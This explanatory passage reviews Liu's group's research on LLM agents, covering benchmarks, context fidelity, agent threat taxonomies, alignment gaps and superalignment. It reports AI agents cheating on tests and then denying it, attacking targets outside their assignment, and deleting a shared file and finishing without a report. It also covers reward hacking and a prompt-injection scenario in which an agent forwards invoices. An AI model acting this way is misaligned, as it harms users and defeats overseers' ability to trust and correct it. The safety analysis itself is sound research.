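A search can find a workflow that scores well without showing which parts of it matter. *OPEx* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a project Liu co-supervised, changed one component of an agent at a time. The agent controls a robot in ALFRED, a simulated home, and uses camera images to follow household instructions. Vision models turn the images into a map. An LLM planner splits the instruction into subtasks, a second LLM (the observer) describes the surroundings, and a third (the executor) picks skills such as going to a table. Fixed rules convert each skill into movements.

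In rooms that did not appear in the training data, the versions performed as follows:

| Version | Tasks completed (%) | Goal conditions met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.9 | 48.6 |
| Better vision models | 40.8 | 51.3 |
| Perfect vision | 59.4 | 66.2 |
| No planner | 30.6 | 40.2 |
| No observer | 37.8 | 45.6 |

Perfect vision raises the completion rate by 23.5 points, and removing the planner lowers it by 5.3. These figures can't be used to compare the importance of vision and planning, because Shi and colleagues tested perfect vision but not a perfect planner. The executor is also GPT-4, so it still plans when the planner is removed. The observer contributed little, perhaps because GPT-4 can pick out what it needs from a long text by itself. With a weaker model as the executor, the observer might have been worth keeping.

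Shi and colleagues then moved to ALFWorld, a text version of the same household tasks, to set vision and movement aside. Across 134 games, an earlier method called ReAct succeeded in 66% and OPEx in 73%. They then split the work between a reasoning agent and an acting agent and gave both some general knowledge of the environment, such as that the robot can hold only one object. Success rose to 78% when the agents had gained this knowledge by exploring and to 84% when people supplied it. The rise from 73% to 78% could come from the split or from the knowledge, but the further rise to 84% comes from better knowledge.

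On ALFRED's unseen test rooms, OPEx completed 41.3% of tasks, against 24.5% for an earlier system called FILM. That result comes from the version of OPEx with better vision models, so the whole lead can't be attributed to the language models. OPEx also took long routes, and its score falls to 12.6% when weighted by path length.

### Agents in a murder mystery

A household task has a visible end state, but an agent may win a conversation game by guessing. In *Deciphering Digital Detectives* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2023), Liu and three co-authors studied this problem using Jubensha, a Chinese murder-mystery game. Each player reads a private script, questions the others and votes for a suspect, and only the murderer may lie. The researchers collected 1,115 game scripts and used four to test agents based on GPT-3.5.

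Besides counting wins, the researchers tested what the agents had learned. They used GPT models to generate 720 factual questions from the scripts, and they wrote 56 questions themselves that require inference. To answer one of these, about who made a noise in a ventilation duct, an agent has to match the timelines of two characters.

Agents with no memory of the conversation answered 30.5% of factual questions about other characters correctly. Accuracy rose to 40.2% when agents could retrieve past dialogue, to 47.1% with an added step that fills in details missing from an agent's draft reply, and to 49.8% with a further step that checks the reply against the agent's script. The last two steps affect what an agent tells others, so those gains came largely from agents disclosing more to each other. Accuracy on questions about an agent's own character stayed near 77% throughout.

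On the inference questions, GPT-4 was in some cases nearly three times as accurate as GPT-3.5 when both had the same information.

GPT models also graded the answers. Two human annotators checked samples, and Wu and colleagues report strong agreement. But in one of their own examples, GPT-4 gave 4 out of 5 to an explanation that they marked as having flawed and irrelevant premises and a tenuous conclusion. A 4 counted as good in the comparison with human graders.

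### Operating a computer

*OSCAR* (Wang and Liu, 2024) is an agent that uses a computer or phone through its ordinary controls. It is a state machine, a program that follows rules for moving between a few defined states. OSCAR observes the screen, plans, acts and verifies the result. It receives a screenshot and the operating system's list of buttons and text fields with their positions, and it acts by writing short Python programs that click or type.

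If a program fails, OSCAR reads the error message and plans again. When it judges the task complete, a script checks the relevant files or settings. If the check fails, OSCAR can revise one subtask and keep the rest of its plan. For example, if it is asked to turn a slide deck into a video and play it, and the export fails, it can revise the export step without starting over.

OSCAR completed 24.5% of the 369 desktop tasks in OSWorld, compared with 18.8% for FRIDAY, the next best agent tested. On GAIA, whose questions often need several tools, it scored 28.7% against 24.0%. Its lead on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld was small, 61.6% against 59.9%, and the competing agent AppAgent did much better on the easy tasks. OSCAR kept about 70% of its performance with plain screenshots and about 80% without its detailed planning. Because Wang and Liu simplified both components, this comparison is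 fairer than the one in OPEx. It also suggests that perception was the larger problem.

None of OSCAR's failures came from wrongly treating a task as finished, because the checking script supplied with each benchmark task sent it back to planning. Everyday requests, such as one for a slide deck, don't come with a way to check the result, so OSCAR would need another way to tell whether it had succeeded.

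Liu has continued to work on screen control. Liu's Mila page lists *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*, a paper about locating items on a screen. Other researchers have made the tests harder. According to Mila, WebArena-Pro, a benchmark of web tasks presented in May 2026, adds audio and video. The best agent tested, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 37.0% of the tasks within 50 steps.

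### Proposing new materials

Checking an agent's work is harder still when nobody knows the right answer. *Accelerated Inorganic Materials Design with Generative AI Agents* (Takahara, Mizoguchi and Liu, 2025) describes MatAgent, which looks for crystals with a chosen property. In each of 15 rounds, an LLM selects one of four aids to help it propose a chemical composition. A second model generates possible crystal structures for that composition, and a third predicts their formation energy, the energy change when elements combine into a compound. The LLM then uses the prediction to revise its proposal.

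The four aids are:

- the last three proposals and their results;
- the three most successful proposals so far, with the reasoning behind them;
- a periodic table that suggests related elements;
- a knowledge base of 10,000 pairs of materials, in which GPT-4o explains why their properties differ.

Takahara and colleagues counted a run as successful if any proposal came within 0.25 electronvolts per atom of the target. For the hardest target, −3.8, GPT-4o succeeded in 5 of 20 runs without the aids, 9 with all four, and 13 with the knowledge base alone, so adding more aids did not always help. But all four together raised the share of novel compositions from 25% to 75%.

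Without the aids, OpenAI's o3-mini had a high success rate, but about 60% of its candidates were hafnium oxide, a well-known stable compound, and none of its best candidates was new. A score based on energy alone would still have rated it highly, which is why the second measure matters. With the aids, 55% of o3-mini's best candidates were valid, distinct and novel.

"Novel" here means absent from a particular data set, and "successful" means that a model predicted the desired value. Takahara and colleagues report no laboratory test of the proposed materials. An agent that keeps adjusting its proposals to improve their predicted values may settle on materials that score well only because the predictor is wrong. Takahara and colleagues acknowledge that MatAgent does not check whether the LLM's reasoning is correct, which weakens their claim that its explanations make the design process interpretable.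 According to the University of Tokyo's Institute of Industrial Science, the researchers now want to handle several properties at once and consider how easy a material would be to make.

*Materealize* (2026), a later multi-agent system, adds synthesis planning and proposes 100 candidates with instructions for making them, but an experimenter still has to carry those instructions out. A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory described in *Agentic AI and Machine Learning for Accelerated Materials Discovery and Applications* (2026), uses robots to carry out synthesis. Trying to make a material can reveal problems that MatAgent's energy prediction cannot, such as ingredients that don't react or that form a different compound.

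## Reliability, safety and alignment

It would be a reliability failure if MatAgent pursued its user's goal but got the chemistry wrong and proposed a crystal that nobody can make. Security is an agent's resistance to attackers. It would be a security failure if an agent read an instruction that someone had planted on a supplier's web page and then forwarded its user's invoices to a stranger, however accurately the agent reads web pages. Alignment means pursuing acceptable goals by acceptable means. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a store of software files shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

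Reliability, safety and alignment can overlap. If an agent deletes a file that it had no way of knowing was in use, that is a reliability failure. But success in one area doesn't guarantee success in another. Liu's group has done much more experimental work on reliability than on the other two.

### Answering from the given text

An LLM may answer from what it learned in training even when the user has supplied a document with a different answer. Asked about the notice period in a lease, it may give the usual one month even if the lease requires three. *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), on which Liu is one of the two corresponding authors, addresses this problem with a training method called CARE. CARE trains a model to copy relevant passages from the supplied text into its written reasoning before it answers, so the model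 needs no separate search system.

In the first of two training stages, Wang and colleagues taught smaller models to quote supporting evidence as they reason. To make the training examples, they had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that marks the sentences supporting each answer. They kept the correct answers, had a second model work the supporting sentences into the reasoning, and put markers around the quoted evidence. The smaller models learned the format from 7,739 of these examples.

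The second stage is reinforcement learning, and it needs no marked evidence. The model writes several answers to each question, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The score is:

R = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.2 × retrieval

Accuracy is the F1 overlap between the model's answer and the correct answer. The retrieval part rewards the model if everything it marks as evidence occurs in the supplied text. It doesn't check whether the evidence is relevant, so a wrong answer with an irrelevant quotation from the text could still receive 0.3. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the constraint is loose, but a correct answer gets a much larger reward, which limits the incentive to exploit it.

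They tested CARE on four sets of ordinary questions and one set of counterfactual questions, which use Wikipedia passages with altered facts. If a passage puts the Eiffel Tower in Lyon, for example, the correct answer is Lyon. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Ordinary, original model | Ordinary, CARE | Counterfactual, original model | Counterfactual, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 44.5 | 59.8 | 48.1 | 61.8 |
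| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.8 | 56.8 | 58.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 51.6 | 61.6 | 64.4 | 67.8 |

CARE also beat methods that train a model to search the web. Those methods did worse than the original models on the counterfactual questions, which is unsurprising because a web search can return the original version of an altered fact. The comparison between CARE and the original models is more informative. CARE's gain on the counterfactual questions shrinks from 13.7 points to 6.2 and 3.4 as the original model's score rises. None of the models has more than 14 billion parameters, so CARE may add less to the much larger models now in use.

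Wang and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with parts of the method removed. The full method raised the average across all five test sets from 48.3 to 58.4. Training without the retrieval reward raised it to 54.4, so more than half of the gain came from rewarding correct answers in the usual way. On the counterfactual questions, however, that version scored 57.3, slightly below the original model. Adding the retrieval reward raised this to 60.6, and moving gradually from short texts to longer ones raised it to 64.6. The retrieval reward also added 3.6 points on MuSiQue, a test set whose texts contain no altered facts.

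Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model faithful to its text will repeat the text's errors. Anyone who can tamper with the text might also be able to mislead such a model more easily. The researchers' tests include altered facts but no hostile instructions.

### Threats inside and outside the agent

Liu and colleagues classify threats by where they arise. Intrinsic threats concern weaknesses in the agent's LLM, perception and action. Extrinsic threats come from its interactions with memory systems, environments and other agents.

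| Location | Main classes of threat |
|---|---|
| LLM (intrinsic) | Bypassed safety training, planted instructions, corrupted training data, loss of private data, hallucination, misalignment |
| Perception (intrinsic) | Deceptive inputs, ordinary misperception |
| Action (intrinsic) | Compromised tools, misuse of tools, excessive permissions |
| Memory (extrinsic) | Corrupted documents in the store |
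| Environment (extrinsic) | False sensor signals, manipulated data, overload |
| Other agents (extrinsic) | Deception, secret collusion, leaks, spreading errors |

The scheme helps engineers locate failures, but it mixes different kinds. It includes hallucination, which can occur without an attacker. Liu and colleagues also classify the exploitation of an agent with harmless goals as misalignment, though it is a security problem by the distinction above. Memory is also hard to classify. It is part of the agent's internal mental state in the agent loop, but an external database in the safety chapters. If the memory were stored in the network's weights, as in R³Mem, the same corrupted record would be an intrinsic threat.

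They recommend defences including isolated environments for running tools, monitoring, minimal permissions, and user confirmation before risky actions. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), which tests agents built on 13 LLMs, suggests why minimal permissions matter. Its defences mostly change the wording that the model receives. The best defence against instructions added to the user's request cut the average success rate of attacks from 78% to 44%, while the best defence against instructions hidden in a tool's output cut it only from 28% to 25%. By contrast, an agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, whatever it has read.

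### The alignment gap

Liu and colleagues distinguish an ideal reward R\*, which reflects perfect adherence to a set of safety and ethical norms A, from the reward R that is actually observed. For an input x and an output y, the alignment gap is:

Δ(y, x) = |R\*(y | x, A) − R(y | x, A)|

They multiply the gap by a weight λ to get a penalty for use in training or evaluation.

One of their examples is an agent that cleans a room by throwing everything into a closet. If its reward counts visible objects and gives this a perfect 1, while the ideal reward gives it 0.2, the gap between the two is 0.8. If the designers then correct the reward so that it also gives 0.2, but don't retrain the agent, the gap falls to zero even though the agent still uses the closet.

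The formula therefore measures how inaccurately a reward scores an output, which is useful for finding loopholes, but not how badly the agent behaves. To measure behaviour, one could subtract the ideal reward of the actual output from that of the best possible output. Both versions need the ideal reward function, R\*, which nobody knows how to write down. Liu and colleagues call human values ambiguous, dependent on context and sometimes conflicting.

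### Superalignment

The usual way to align an LLM is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the LLM's answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training steers the LLM towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Liu and colleagues raise three objections to relying on RLHF for agents. People tend to judge whether an answer looks right at the time, so their feedback gives little guidance on long-term goals. Reward models oversimplify tasks with many steps. Agents can also find loopholes that earn high scores, a problem called reward hacking. AFlow's search is also vulnerable to reward hacking, because it keeps whatever scores best.

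Their alternative is superalignment. They take the term from OpenAI, which used it in 2023 for the problem of aligning AI much more capable than people, but they mean an objective with three parts:

- task performance, for doing the immediate job well;
- goal adherence, for keeping to long-term aims, including safety constraints and the user's priorities;
- norm compliance, for staying within ethical and legal limits.

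The agent would also break long-term goals into smaller ones that people can inspect. Liu and colleagues give no formula for combining the parts. A weighted sum, the simplest choice, could favor an agent that violates norms. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for the task, 0.2 for the goal and 0.2 for norms, and an agent has to find subscribers for a newsletter. An honest campaign scores 0.6 on the task, 0.8 on the goal and 1 on norms, for a total of 0.72. Signing people up without their consent scores 1, 0.8 and 0, for a total of 0.76, so the agent would prefer it. More weight on norms would reverse the order, but somebody has to choose that weight, and Liu and colleagues list how to balance rewards among the unsolved problems. A rule that forbids certain actions outright would keep a high task score from outweighing a violation, but only for actions that the people who wrote it foresaw.

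Superalignment is best read as a proposal, because the evidence for it is weak. Liu and colleagues write that agents with composite objectives are more robust in long interactions and outperform conventionally aligned ones, but they give no figures. In the first version of the survey, they cite three papers for this. The bibliography places one of them at the 40th NeurIPS conference in 2023, but that year's conference was the 37th, so readers may want to confirm that the paper exists before relying on it. Another trains systems of several models on preferences, a method related to RLHF. They also cite a 2019 paper about exploration for the claim that models with composite objectives adjust their weights in real time.

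Training on pairs of safer and less safe answers, a more conventional approach, has better evidence behind it. Liu and colleagues describe experiments by Alami and others in which it made models significantly safer but somewhat reduced their general performance, especially in mathematics.

### Does risk grow with capability?

Liu and colleagues define the safety scaling law as the mathematical relation between a model's capabilities and the safety measures needed to keep its risk acceptable. They don't write the relation down. Instead they collect findings, including the claim that more capable models "inherently face higher vulnerability surfaces". Some of the figures are hard to trace:

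| Claim | Source given |
|---|---|
| Models optimised for helpfulness have 37% more safety-critical failures | Ruan and others, a study of simulated tool use |
| Commercial models score 29% higher on safety, at a 15% cost in performance | Ying and others, a benchmark for models that handle images and text |
| Model size explains 42% of the variance in safety, and data quality 68% | None |
| Models that handle images fail 2.1 times as often when they have to link words to parts of an image | None |

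The two shares of variance add up to 110%. This is possible if the effects of size and data quality overlap, but then neither figure measures what size or data quality contributes by itself.

For the central claim about capability, the bibliography leads to a paper on agents that learn by reflecting on their experience. Liu and colleagues probably meant *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, which compares attack success with the models' general capability, as their own figure does. Its results include these:

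| Model | Ordinary tasks completed (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) | Combined score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 1.5 | 20.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 67.6 | 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | 79.0 | 64.4 | 28.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0 | 56.4 | 43.6 |

The combined score multiplies the share of tasks completed by the share of attacks that failed. LLaMA3-8B looks secure mainly because it is too weak to carry out most tasks, including an attacker's. Attack success rises with capability, then falls among the most capable models, which refuse more often. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), a later test of ten agents, also found that more capable models were easier to attack, but it did not find the drop at the top. Neither result shows that capability inherently makes a model more or less secure.

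In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published results for newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One test of 20 models measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. Both are among the most capable models on the market. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, and several open models also ranked near the bottom. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%.

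The ranking suggests that capability alone doesn't make agents riskier. But cheating is an alignment failure, while the attack tests measure security, so these results can't directly refute the earlier ones. Other tests of alignment are less encouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and every action was simulated.

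A newer model cheated much less than an older one from the same company in one test, but a newer model misbehaved more in the other. No single law relating capability to risk can describe both results. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the kind of risk and on how the developer trained the model. Liu and colleagues come close to this view when they note that safety and performance tend to rise together in open models and to conflict in commercial ones. Capability may still affect how serious a failure is. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, which the rate of cheating doesn't measure.

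### The AI-45° rule

For the future, Liu and colleagues recommend the AI-45° rule from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024) imagine a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other. Ideally, both would improve at the same rate, along a 45-degree line, with some flexibility around it. Yang and colleagues believe that safety lags far behind capability, a state they call "crippled AI".

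They add two kinds of threshold. Red lines mark five potentially catastrophic outcomes taken from the International Dialogues on AI Safety: autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Yellow lines are early warnings. Models below them would need only basic testing, while those above would need stricter safeguards.

This is a position paper, and its line is an ideal, not a measured trend. The line's angle also depends on the graph's units, and there is no agreed unit for safety. Improving safety and capability at the same pace also doesn't close an existing gap. If capability is at 60 and safety at 20, and each gains 10 points a year, safety stays 40 points behind. The thresholds are more practical because an evaluator can test for a particular dangerous ability without measuring all of safety on one scale.

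### Risks between agents

Liu and colleagues warn that cooperating agents may leak data, pass on errors, or spread the effects of an attack from one compromised agent to the rest. They cite a demonstration of the last risk, in which a compromised agent passed planted instructions to others.

In their conclusion, Liu and colleagues predict that agents will turn individual know-how into collective intelligence because they can copy it without limit. The warning complicates that hope, since agents that copy useful skills so easily might also copy bad habits.

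There is also some evidence against this worry. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that agents may not become less safe when they interact on Moltbook, a shared online environment for agents. This finding is tentative and covers only one environment, so it doesn't show that agents working together on a task would stay safe.

### Autonomy and oversight

A foundation agent is supposed to work towards long-term goals without step-by-step human intervention, and its reward is part of its own changing mental state. But Liu and colleagues want users to confirm financial transactions and system changes, and they want agents to be monitored continuously.

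The first part of this conflict is manageable. An agent planning a conference could compare venues by itself for a week and ask for approval only before paying a deposit, which would still leave it a good deal of autonomy.

A reward that changes over time is a harder problem. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents should recalibrate their goals as social norms and circumstances change, but they concede that nobody knows how to let a model update its values without compromising its alignment.

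Their framework suggests a further difficulty, which they don't discuss. If an agent's goals drift, its idea of a risky action may drift too. The conference agent might come to treat deposits as routine and stop asking for approval. The approval rule should therefore be somewhere the agent can't change it, for example in a bank account that blocks any payment above 500 dollars until a person agrees. Someone also has to keep a fixed copy of the original goals to check the agent against.

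People also need to understand what they are approving. Yang and colleagues want operators to be able to follow a model's reasoning and correct it as it runs. This would be difficult with the kind of latent reasoning Liu's group has developed.

### How much of the group's work is about safety

Liu's Mila profile does not list safety among his research topics and contains no statement by him on AI safety. The abstract of his 2025 keynote mentions safety only as one of the survey's four parts. The positions described here on threats, superalignment and scaling are therefore the collective views of Liu and his coauthors on the survey.

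The publications listed on Liu's profile give a rough idea of the group's priorities. Of the 11 different papers (a twelfth entry is a duplicate), CARE is the only one mainly about reliability, and none is mainly about security or alignment. But the list is only a sample and omits the survey. In the survey's first version, the part on safety takes up 29 of the about 190 pages before the bibliography, or 15%.
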